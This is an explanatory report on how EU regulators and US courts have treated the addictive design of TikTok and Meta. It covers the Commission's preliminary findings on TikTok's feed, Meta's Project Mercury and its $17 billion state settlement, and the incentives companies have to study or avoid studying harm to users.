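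Other groups have found similar weaknesses. According to EDRi, a network of digital rights organizations, Google acknowledges in its assessment that YouTube's design may stimulate addictive behaviour. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, which examines risks to elections and public debate, found no substantive progress in the second set of reports.

The regulators' yearly overview has also attracted criticism. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the Board needs to examine companies' assessments critically and use in-depth studies by academics and campaigners. Otherwise, an official report could repeat a company's description of its own safeguards without anyone having tested it.

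Companies reasonably complain that the law doesn't specify what a good assessment looks like. The law firm Slaughter and May observes that Articles 34 and 35 don't mention addictive design. The phrase "addictive behaviour" appears only in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose but have no formal legal force. The firm argues that a regulated company should know with reasonable certainty how to comply.

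This objection is weaker for children. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors under another part of the law, Article 28. They list concrete measures, such as turning off autoplay (Verfassungsblog, 2026). Companies have less guidance on adults. An EU official told RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, that companies must take account of "the best scientific evidence", but the evidence on how feeds affect well-being is incomplete, and researchers disagree about it.

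### The February 2026 finding on addictive design

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to IT-Online. Almost two years later, it preliminarily found that TikTok hadn't adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations could harm users' physical and mental well-being (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026).

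The Commission considered that TikTok had disregarded important signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also judged that users could dismiss the time-management tools too easily, and that parental controls took time and skill to set up. The Commission drew its evidence from TikTok's assessments, internal data and answers to requests for information, and from published research and interviews with experts on subjects such as behavioural addiction.

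TikTok could count every user's night-time use with almost no effort, so leaving it out of an assessment of compulsive use is hard to justify, even though it doesn't measure harm directly.

The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. TikTok called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform", according to The Journal's *EU tells TikTok it needs to change 'addictive' design*.

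### The November 2026 finding on the feed

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding about how TikTok ranks videos. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more of whatever kind of video a user shows interest in. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos concern subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. Its preliminary view is that TikTok neither adequately assessed this risk nor took effective measures against it. Officials told Martin that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommendations.

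According to Martin, the investigators obtained TikTok's internal records and examined about 20,000 videos, with advice from mental health professionals and specialists in system design. They chose videos that were legal and followed TikTok's rules, including some from the trend "what I eat in a day". Officials argued that watching hundreds of these in a row could damage someone's mental well-being.

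The Commission judged each of TikTok's safeguards inadequate. It said dispersion didn't reduce repetition enough and refreshing the feed helped only briefly. It also said the "Not interested" button stopped working after a while because the algorithm "prioritises showing users content based on viewing time" (press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds*, 2026).

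Independent research supports parts of this account. Jamie and colleagues' test accounts and the viewing histories donated by people with eating disorders both suggest that viewing time strongly influences TikTok's feed, but neither shows how much harm the repetition causes.

The Commission's own tests are harder to judge because officials kept the methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them. Officials did say that the tests didn't require access to the exact algorithm. Outsiders can't tell whether the 20,000 videos came from real users' feeds or from test accounts, or how often the experts agreed about them. The source matters because test accounts can end up with much narrower feeds than real users do.

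TikTok called the EU's findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gave users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). TikTok could publicly test its claim about user control by reporting what happens to people's feeds in the weeks after they press "Not interested".

### What "preliminary" means

A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's case against a company. The Commission has not yet ruled that TikTok broke the law on either point. TikTok may now examine the investigation file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the Board. The Commission can then drop the case, accept binding commitments to change the service, or issue a non-compliance decision, which TikTok could challenge in the EU's courts. In December 2025, the Commission accepted commitments from TikTok to settle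 a separate dispute over advertising transparency.

A non-compliance decision can lead to a fine of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, depending on how serious, prolonged and frequent the breach was. Martin notes that neither TikTok nor its parent company, ByteDance, publishes its global revenue.

Under Article 34, the Commission has to show that TikTok's risk assessment was inadequate, and under Article 35, that its mitigation measures were inadequate. It doesn't have to prove that the feed made anyone ill. The small average effects found in deactivation experiments are a weak defence for TikTok, because a company can fail to examine a risk that later turns out to be small. For the same reason, a final decision against TikTok would not establish that its feed makes people worse off on average.

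The process is slow. The German digital rights organization Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counts five preliminary findings against TikTok and complains that the company has faced no far-reaching consequences (*EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch*, 2026). More than two and a half years passed between the opening of the proceedings and the finding on the feed, and a platform can change its ranking many times in that period. Officials say they spent the time building advanced testing tools, which could make later cases quicker.

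Those cases may involve other companies, because officials told Martin they were looking beyond TikTok. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, reports in *The addictive design of Instagram and Facebook violates the Digital Services Act* that the Commission has also found fault with Meta's assessment of infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement when recommending content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule.

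### Whether the proposed changes would help

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly.

Five days after the finding, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's own scientific service, published *Addictive online design* (2026), a review of the field. It covers the business model behind such design, the psychology that makes it effective, the possible risks to well-being, and what researchers know about policy measures, including gaps and points of debate. A regulator can use a review like this to decide which measures to try, but it can't replace a test on the platform concerned.

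Removing viewing time would stop the system from treating a long look at an upsetting video as a request for more. But every user provides viewing time, and without it the system would depend on the minority who press buttons. Explicit preferences carry risks too, since a person with an eating disorder may deliberately ask for dieting videos. When Milli and colleagues simulated a Twitter feed based on stated preferences, the feed became less angry but more politically one-sided.

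The evidence on breaks and time limits is mixed. Limits reduced use in the digital addiction study by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, where people chose their own, but had little effect in Bradley and Howard's experiments, where the researchers set them. The Chinese platform's bedtime reminders backfired. If a regulator had ordered those reminders and checked only that the company sent them, it would have counted them as a success.

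Regular testing is therefore the most important item on the Commission's list, provided the tests measure more than viewing time. The company could test each change on a random group of users and compare their sleep, mood and exposure to repeated content with other users'. If removing viewing time made people's feeds worse, the Commission would need to be willing to withdraw the idea.

### Assessing a risk without an agreed measure

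Article 34 requires companies to assess harm to well-being but doesn't define well-being or specify how to measure it. A company can exploit this by reporting whatever figures look good. The Commission could also call almost any assessment inadequate, since there is always something else to measure.

Narrower measures would reduce both problems. TikTok could report how many teenagers receive at least twenty dieting videos in a day. If the figure were 3% without dispersion and 2% with it, dispersion would prevent a third of the cases, but 200,000 out of 10 million teenagers would still receive that many. A regulator, an auditor and a company can argue productively about whether 200,000 is too many, which they can't do with a rating of "Medium".

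Someone would still have to justify setting the threshold at twenty rather than ten and applying it to dieting videos rather than football. Once the threshold had legal consequences, TikTok would also have a reason to keep exposure just below it. To prevent this, the Commission could ask for the full distribution of exposure and change the themes it checks without notice. Video counts also don't measure how the videos affect people, so TikTok would need to survey the same users about their sleep and mood.

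A duty to assess risk could, however, discourage companies from doing such research, including asking teenagers how they feel, because a study that finds harm gives regulators evidence against them. The law can counter this only if failing to investigate harm is a breach. The Commission took that position in February, when it faulted TikTok for disregarding night-time use, but has not yet defended it in a final decision.

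## Internal research disclosed in United States lawsuits

Some companies study harm to their users and keep the results private. In the United States, people who sue a platform can force it to hand over such research, and lawsuits over harm to young people have revealed several internal studies. The public usually first sees these studies as extracts chosen by one side's lawyers.

### How discovery works, and how quotations mislead

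Before a civil trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath. This stage, called discovery, can give plaintiffs records that outside researchers rarely obtain, such as experiment results, slides and staff messages. The main exception is attorney-client privilege, which lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice.

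Plaintiffs generally can't publish everything they receive. They often quote the material in court filings with passages blacked out, and the judge decides how much the public may read. The process can take years, and a settlement can end it early. Meta's settlement with the states in August 2026 ended a trial before Zuckerberg could testify, according to the Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

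Project Mercury, Meta's 2020 study of people who stopped using Facebook, became public through a 235-page brief by lawyers for six school districts, *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google had asked the judge to reject the districts' claims without a trial. To avoid this, the districts needed to show only that a jury could reasonably side with them, so their lawyers had a strong incentive to pick the evidence that helped them most. They arranged it under headings such as "Meta's knowledge of harms" and "Meta's failure to exercise reasonable care".

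Even an accurate quotation from internal messages can mislead readers who don't know how its author later explained it. *Meta allegedly buried internal research on social media harms* describes messages in which a senior Meta researcher wrote "IG is a drug", meaning Instagram, and a colleague replied, "We're basically pushers." The researcher later testified that the comments were sarcastic. People sometimes joke about things they believe, so the testimony doesn't settle what either of them thought, but it does give a reason to doubt the literal reading.

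The number of alarming quotations can mislead too. Suppose a company's staff write ten million messages, and one in 100,000 looks damning out of context. Lawyers who search them all will find 100 such messages, enough to fill a brief, even if most of the staff would disagree with what those messages say. Test results are better evidence than remarks, but readers still need to know how many people took part, how the researchers chose them and how large the effect was.

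### Project Mercury

LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025) reports that Meta began a project in 2019 to study how its apps affected "polarization, news consumption, well-being, and daily social interactions". In 2020 its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effect of deactivating Facebook. According to internal documents quoted by Carrier Management, an insurance magazine, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison (judging oneself against others).

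The magazine's account omits the number of participants, their ages, the size of the improvements and whether the researchers compared participants with a random group who stayed on Facebook. One employee's description of the result as "causal" suggests that they did. Press versions also differ. The Express Tribune (2025) describes a study of deactivating both Facebook and Instagram, and reports that staff assured Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, that the conclusions were valid. Carrier Management mentions only Facebook and an unnamed employee.

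The table separates the documents, as the plaintiffs quote them, from the plaintiffs' own claims.

| | Quoted internal documents | Plaintiffs' allegation | Meta's public answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result | People felt better on four measures after a week | Meta had causal evidence that its products harmed mental health | The method was flawed |
| The decision to stop | A researcher wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison" | Meta called off further work and blamed the "existing media narrative" | Meta stopped because of the flawed method |
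| Keeping quiet | An employee compared it to tobacco companies "knowing cigs were bad" and hiding it | Meta never disclosed the result and lied to Congress | The plaintiffs rely on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions" |

The underlying documents were not public when the brief appeared, so outsiders could not read the quotations in context. Meta had filed a motion to strike the documents. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal.

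The complaint about the "media narrative" presumably means that participants had heard Facebook was bad for them and so expected to feel better without it. This concern is reasonable, and researchers could test it by asking people beforehand what they expect, then checking whether those who expect no benefit also feel better. Firstpost reports that Meta dropped the project's remaining stages, which left the company with no better result to replace the one it distrusted.

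Other experiments make the direction of the result plausible. In the same year, Allcott and colleagues, working with Meta, also found that leaving Facebook slightly improved people's emotional state. If Mercury's effects were of similar size, Meta had evidence of a small average harm.

The allegation about Congress is harder to judge. The plaintiffs say Meta told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. A study of adults on Facebook would not have answered that question. In an exploratory analysis by Allcott and colleagues, people over 35 accounted for most of the benefit of leaving Facebook. Mercury would contradict Meta's statement much more directly if its participants included teenagers. Even if they did not, Congress would probably have wanted to know about the study.

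### The course of the cases

By August 2026, federal courts had grouped 3,137 lawsuits over young people's use of social media before one judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). The plaintiffs were parents, school districts, states and Native American tribes. Thousands more cases were before California's state courts. Judges in mass litigation usually try a few "bellwether" cases first to help both sides estimate what the rest are worth. Gonzalez Rogers selected 11 such cases.

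| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | The jury awarded $6 million in March 2026 |
| New Mexico's attorney general against Meta | The state won, and the total reached $942 million |
| Breathitt County schools, Kentucky, against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube | The companies settled for $27 million in May 2026, before trial |
| California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey against Meta, Oakland | Meta settled with 47 states for up to $17.1 billion in August 2026 |

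The Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed the woman's health by designing their services to be addictive. In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

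Because of Section 230, the plaintiffs mostly challenge the design of the apps rather than the posts on them. Ranking is hard to classify as one or the other, because a platform designs its ranking system but the system's effect on a user depends on other people's posts.

The Oakland trial lasted less than two weeks. A former Meta data scientist testified that the company had rejected a proposal to turn on Instagram's break reminder by default because of core business metrics. *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the reminder's usage at 0.2% of teens. If the testimony is right, Meta had evidence that an optional tool reached almost nobody and still kept it optional. The parties settled before the court could rule on this.

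In May, the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026) listed January 2027 as the date of the next federal school district trial, which involves schools in Tucson, Arizona.

### What the states' settlement requires

Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement quickly, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta will pay about $12 billion over ten years. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the other $5 billion or so depends on competitors accepting similar restrictions and payments. Even the full $17.1 billion comes to $1.7 billion a year, or less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

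Most of the new rules limit how long and when people under 18 can use Facebook and Instagram. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either one. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the limit will fall to one hour and the block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Meta must also hide the number of likes from teenagers, and the judgment bars it from making misleading statements about its safety features.

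The settlement does much less about ranking. Meta must offer teenagers a chronological feed of posts from friends and accounts they follow, and News From The States reports that it must present this option regularly. Parents can make the chronological feed the default, according to EPIC, a privacy group. Otherwise, teenagers keep the ranked feed unless they switch. Infinite scroll also remains, although the four states had expected to ask the judge to end it. Two teenagers in a thousand used the break reminder. If the same share chose the chronological feed, that would be 20,000 out of ten million. Regular prompts should raise the share, but nobody knows by how much.

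An independent auditor, approved by both Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general, will check compliance. This gives the states more control over the auditor than European regulators have over those that platforms hire under the DSA. The auditor can examine raw data, internal documents and communications, and can question staff. If it finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. Swift (2026) notes that New Mexico failed to get such an auditor in its own court order.

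The auditor can't demand privileged documents. The Illinois Attorney General says the auditor will judge whether Meta follows the terms and whether they work, but for only five years. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that most of the obligations last ten. The public will get summaries of the findings, but the states apparently have to keep the full reports confidential.

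Meta must also "regularly evaluate the prevalence of Teen User exposure to Harmful Experiences", as quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), and the auditor can examine the results. But a fall in exposure wouldn't by itself show that teenagers' well-being had improved.

To find out whether the time limits improve well-being, the auditor would need a comparison group. Georgia joined the settlement but neighbouring Florida did not, so the auditor could survey teenagers in both states before and after the limits begin. That would work only if Meta left its Florida service unchanged, and other differences between the states could still affect the answers.

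EFF opposes the settlement partly because it requires Meta to estimate every user's age and to monitor teenagers more closely. But measuring harm to teenagers requires knowing which users are teenagers. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) objects that Meta will still earn its money by selling young people's attention.

### What a verdict decides

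In an ordinary American civil case, the jury decides whether a claim is more likely true than not. In a case like the one in Los Angeles, the claim concerns one person. The jury hears about her life, her use of the apps and the companies' conduct, and doesn't have to estimate the effect on other users.

A platform can seriously harm one person and still benefit people on average. Suppose that, out of 1,000 users, one loses a full standard deviation of well-being and the other 999 each gain 0.01. The average rises by about 0.009 SD, but the company may still owe damages to that one user. Bellwether cases also aren't a random sample of lawsuits or of users. According to Tech Oversight Project, the companies chose Breathitt as the first school district to go to trial.

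In a consumer protection case, a state may win by showing that a company deceived the public about a risk, even if the risk is small on average. Proving that a company collected children's data without their parents' consent would not show whether its platform affects their mental health.

Meta settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the trial ended without a finding on whether the company's internal research had shown its platforms to be addictive and harmful. After the settlement, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., said that the research had "confirmed the platforms were addictive and harmful", according to News From The States. In June, Gonzalez Rogers had ruled only that disputes over deception and harmful design needed a trial.

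### Whether the verdicts outrun the science

Several critics argue that juries have accepted a claim that research doesn't support. In *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn't Improve Mental Health*, the psychologist Ferguson (2026) writes that time on social media predicts almost nothing about young people's mental health once researchers account for personality, family and school. In *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?*, Cotton and Gleeson (2026) also describe the link as weak.

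Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objects in particular to the word "addiction". It quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist who would reserve the word for a small number of people whose use severely damages their lives and who can't stop. She argues that using the word this precisely strengthens the case for holding platforms accountable, because calling average use an addiction shifts attention from the platform's design to each user's diagnosis.

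Nesi's position is compatible with a verdict for one severely affected person, because a weak correlation across all teenagers can hide a serious effect on a few. Time spent is also a crude measure, since an hour of messaging friends counts the same as an hour of dieting videos. Emory University's *Reducing Social Media Use Improves Mental Health in Young Adults, Research Finds* reports some experimental evidence that using social media less may help young people, although deactivation experiments show that the results vary a good deal.

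The critics are still right that harm is hard to prove in individual cases. Suppose 10% of teenagers would become depressed without heavy use of a platform, and heavy use raises this to 12%. Out of 1,000 heavy users, 120 would become depressed, 20 of them because of the platform. The chance that the platform caused the depression of any one of the 120 is 20/120, or about 17%, well short of "more likely than not". This assumes that the platform doesn't also worsen depression in the other 100.

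A jury would therefore need evidence about the individual plaintiff, such as her medical records, what the feed showed her and whether her symptoms changed when she stopped using it. With such evidence, it could reasonably find for one plaintiff and against another. Yet the same two percentage points would mean 200,000 extra cases of depression among ten million heavy users. Individual lawsuits can miss such a harm entirely, because few of those affected could prove that the platform was responsible.

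### Studying harm or avoiding a record of it

Liability gives companies a reason to find and fix harm early, but it can also discourage them from looking for it, as can the DSA's duty to assess risks. Which effect is stronger depends partly on how courts treat companies that did not know about the harm.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that a feature is harmful. A study would cost $1 million and give a reliable answer, and fixing a harmful feature would cost $40 million. Studying the feature and fixing it if necessary would therefore cost $21 million on average. If the company skips the study and the feature is harmful, it will have to pay damages. With damages of $100 million, skipping the study would cost $50 million on average, so the company should do the study. If courts reduce the damages to $30 million because the company didn't know about the harm, skipping the study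 would cost only $15 million on average, which is cheaper than doing it.

Negligence law can close some of this gap because it covers what a company should have known as well as what it knew. But proving that a company should have run a study is harder than presenting the results of one it ran.

A senior data analyst at Meta told a Tennessee jury that the company should keep its user research internal because he had seen, after a famous leak, how others could misrepresent it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. The sarcastic messages about drugs show that his worry has some basis. However, secrecy makes misreading more likely when part of a study does come out, because nobody outside the company can check the rest.

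Recently unredacted documents suggest that Meta sometimes avoided studying harm. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that the company rebuffed internal efforts to study social media's effect on teenagers' health and set a goal of getting academics to "turn against" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who has linked social media to worsening mental health. The documents don't establish that Meta rebuffed the research for fear of lawsuits, since a company might also turn down a study because of its cost or weak design.

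The tobacco industry is a precedent for both effects of litigation. *INDRA* (2026) describes an AI tool for searching archives of industry documents, including tobacco companies' files. A search for one industry training programme, the "College of Tobacco Knowledge", finds 1,063 different documents, so a historian can read many more than the few a lawyer might quote. The files also record "caution in writing" seminars organized by industry lawyers. When staff learn to write less down, there are fewer records to discover, and staff may also find it harder to warn their managers.

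Companies can also involve lawyers in research and then claim privilege over some of the discussion. At the hearing where she approved the settlement, Gonzalez Rogers raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege. Legal advice needs some confidentiality, but a court can distinguish a lawyer's opinion about a survey from the survey's results.

A rule requiring companies to run certain studies on a fixed schedule would make those studies harder to avoid. Courts could also lower penalties for companies that promptly publish evidence of harm and act on it. The reduction should not cover harm that continues after the discovery, because a company could otherwise publish the finding and continue the harmful practice.

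The timing of the agreement also matters. In the 2020 experiment with outside academics, Meta gave up the power to block publication before anyone knew the results. With Mercury, it could judge the method after seeing the results. If a company and an auditor agreed beforehand on the participants, questions and publication date, the company could still argue that media coverage had influenced people's answers, but it would have to do so publicly, alongside the published data.
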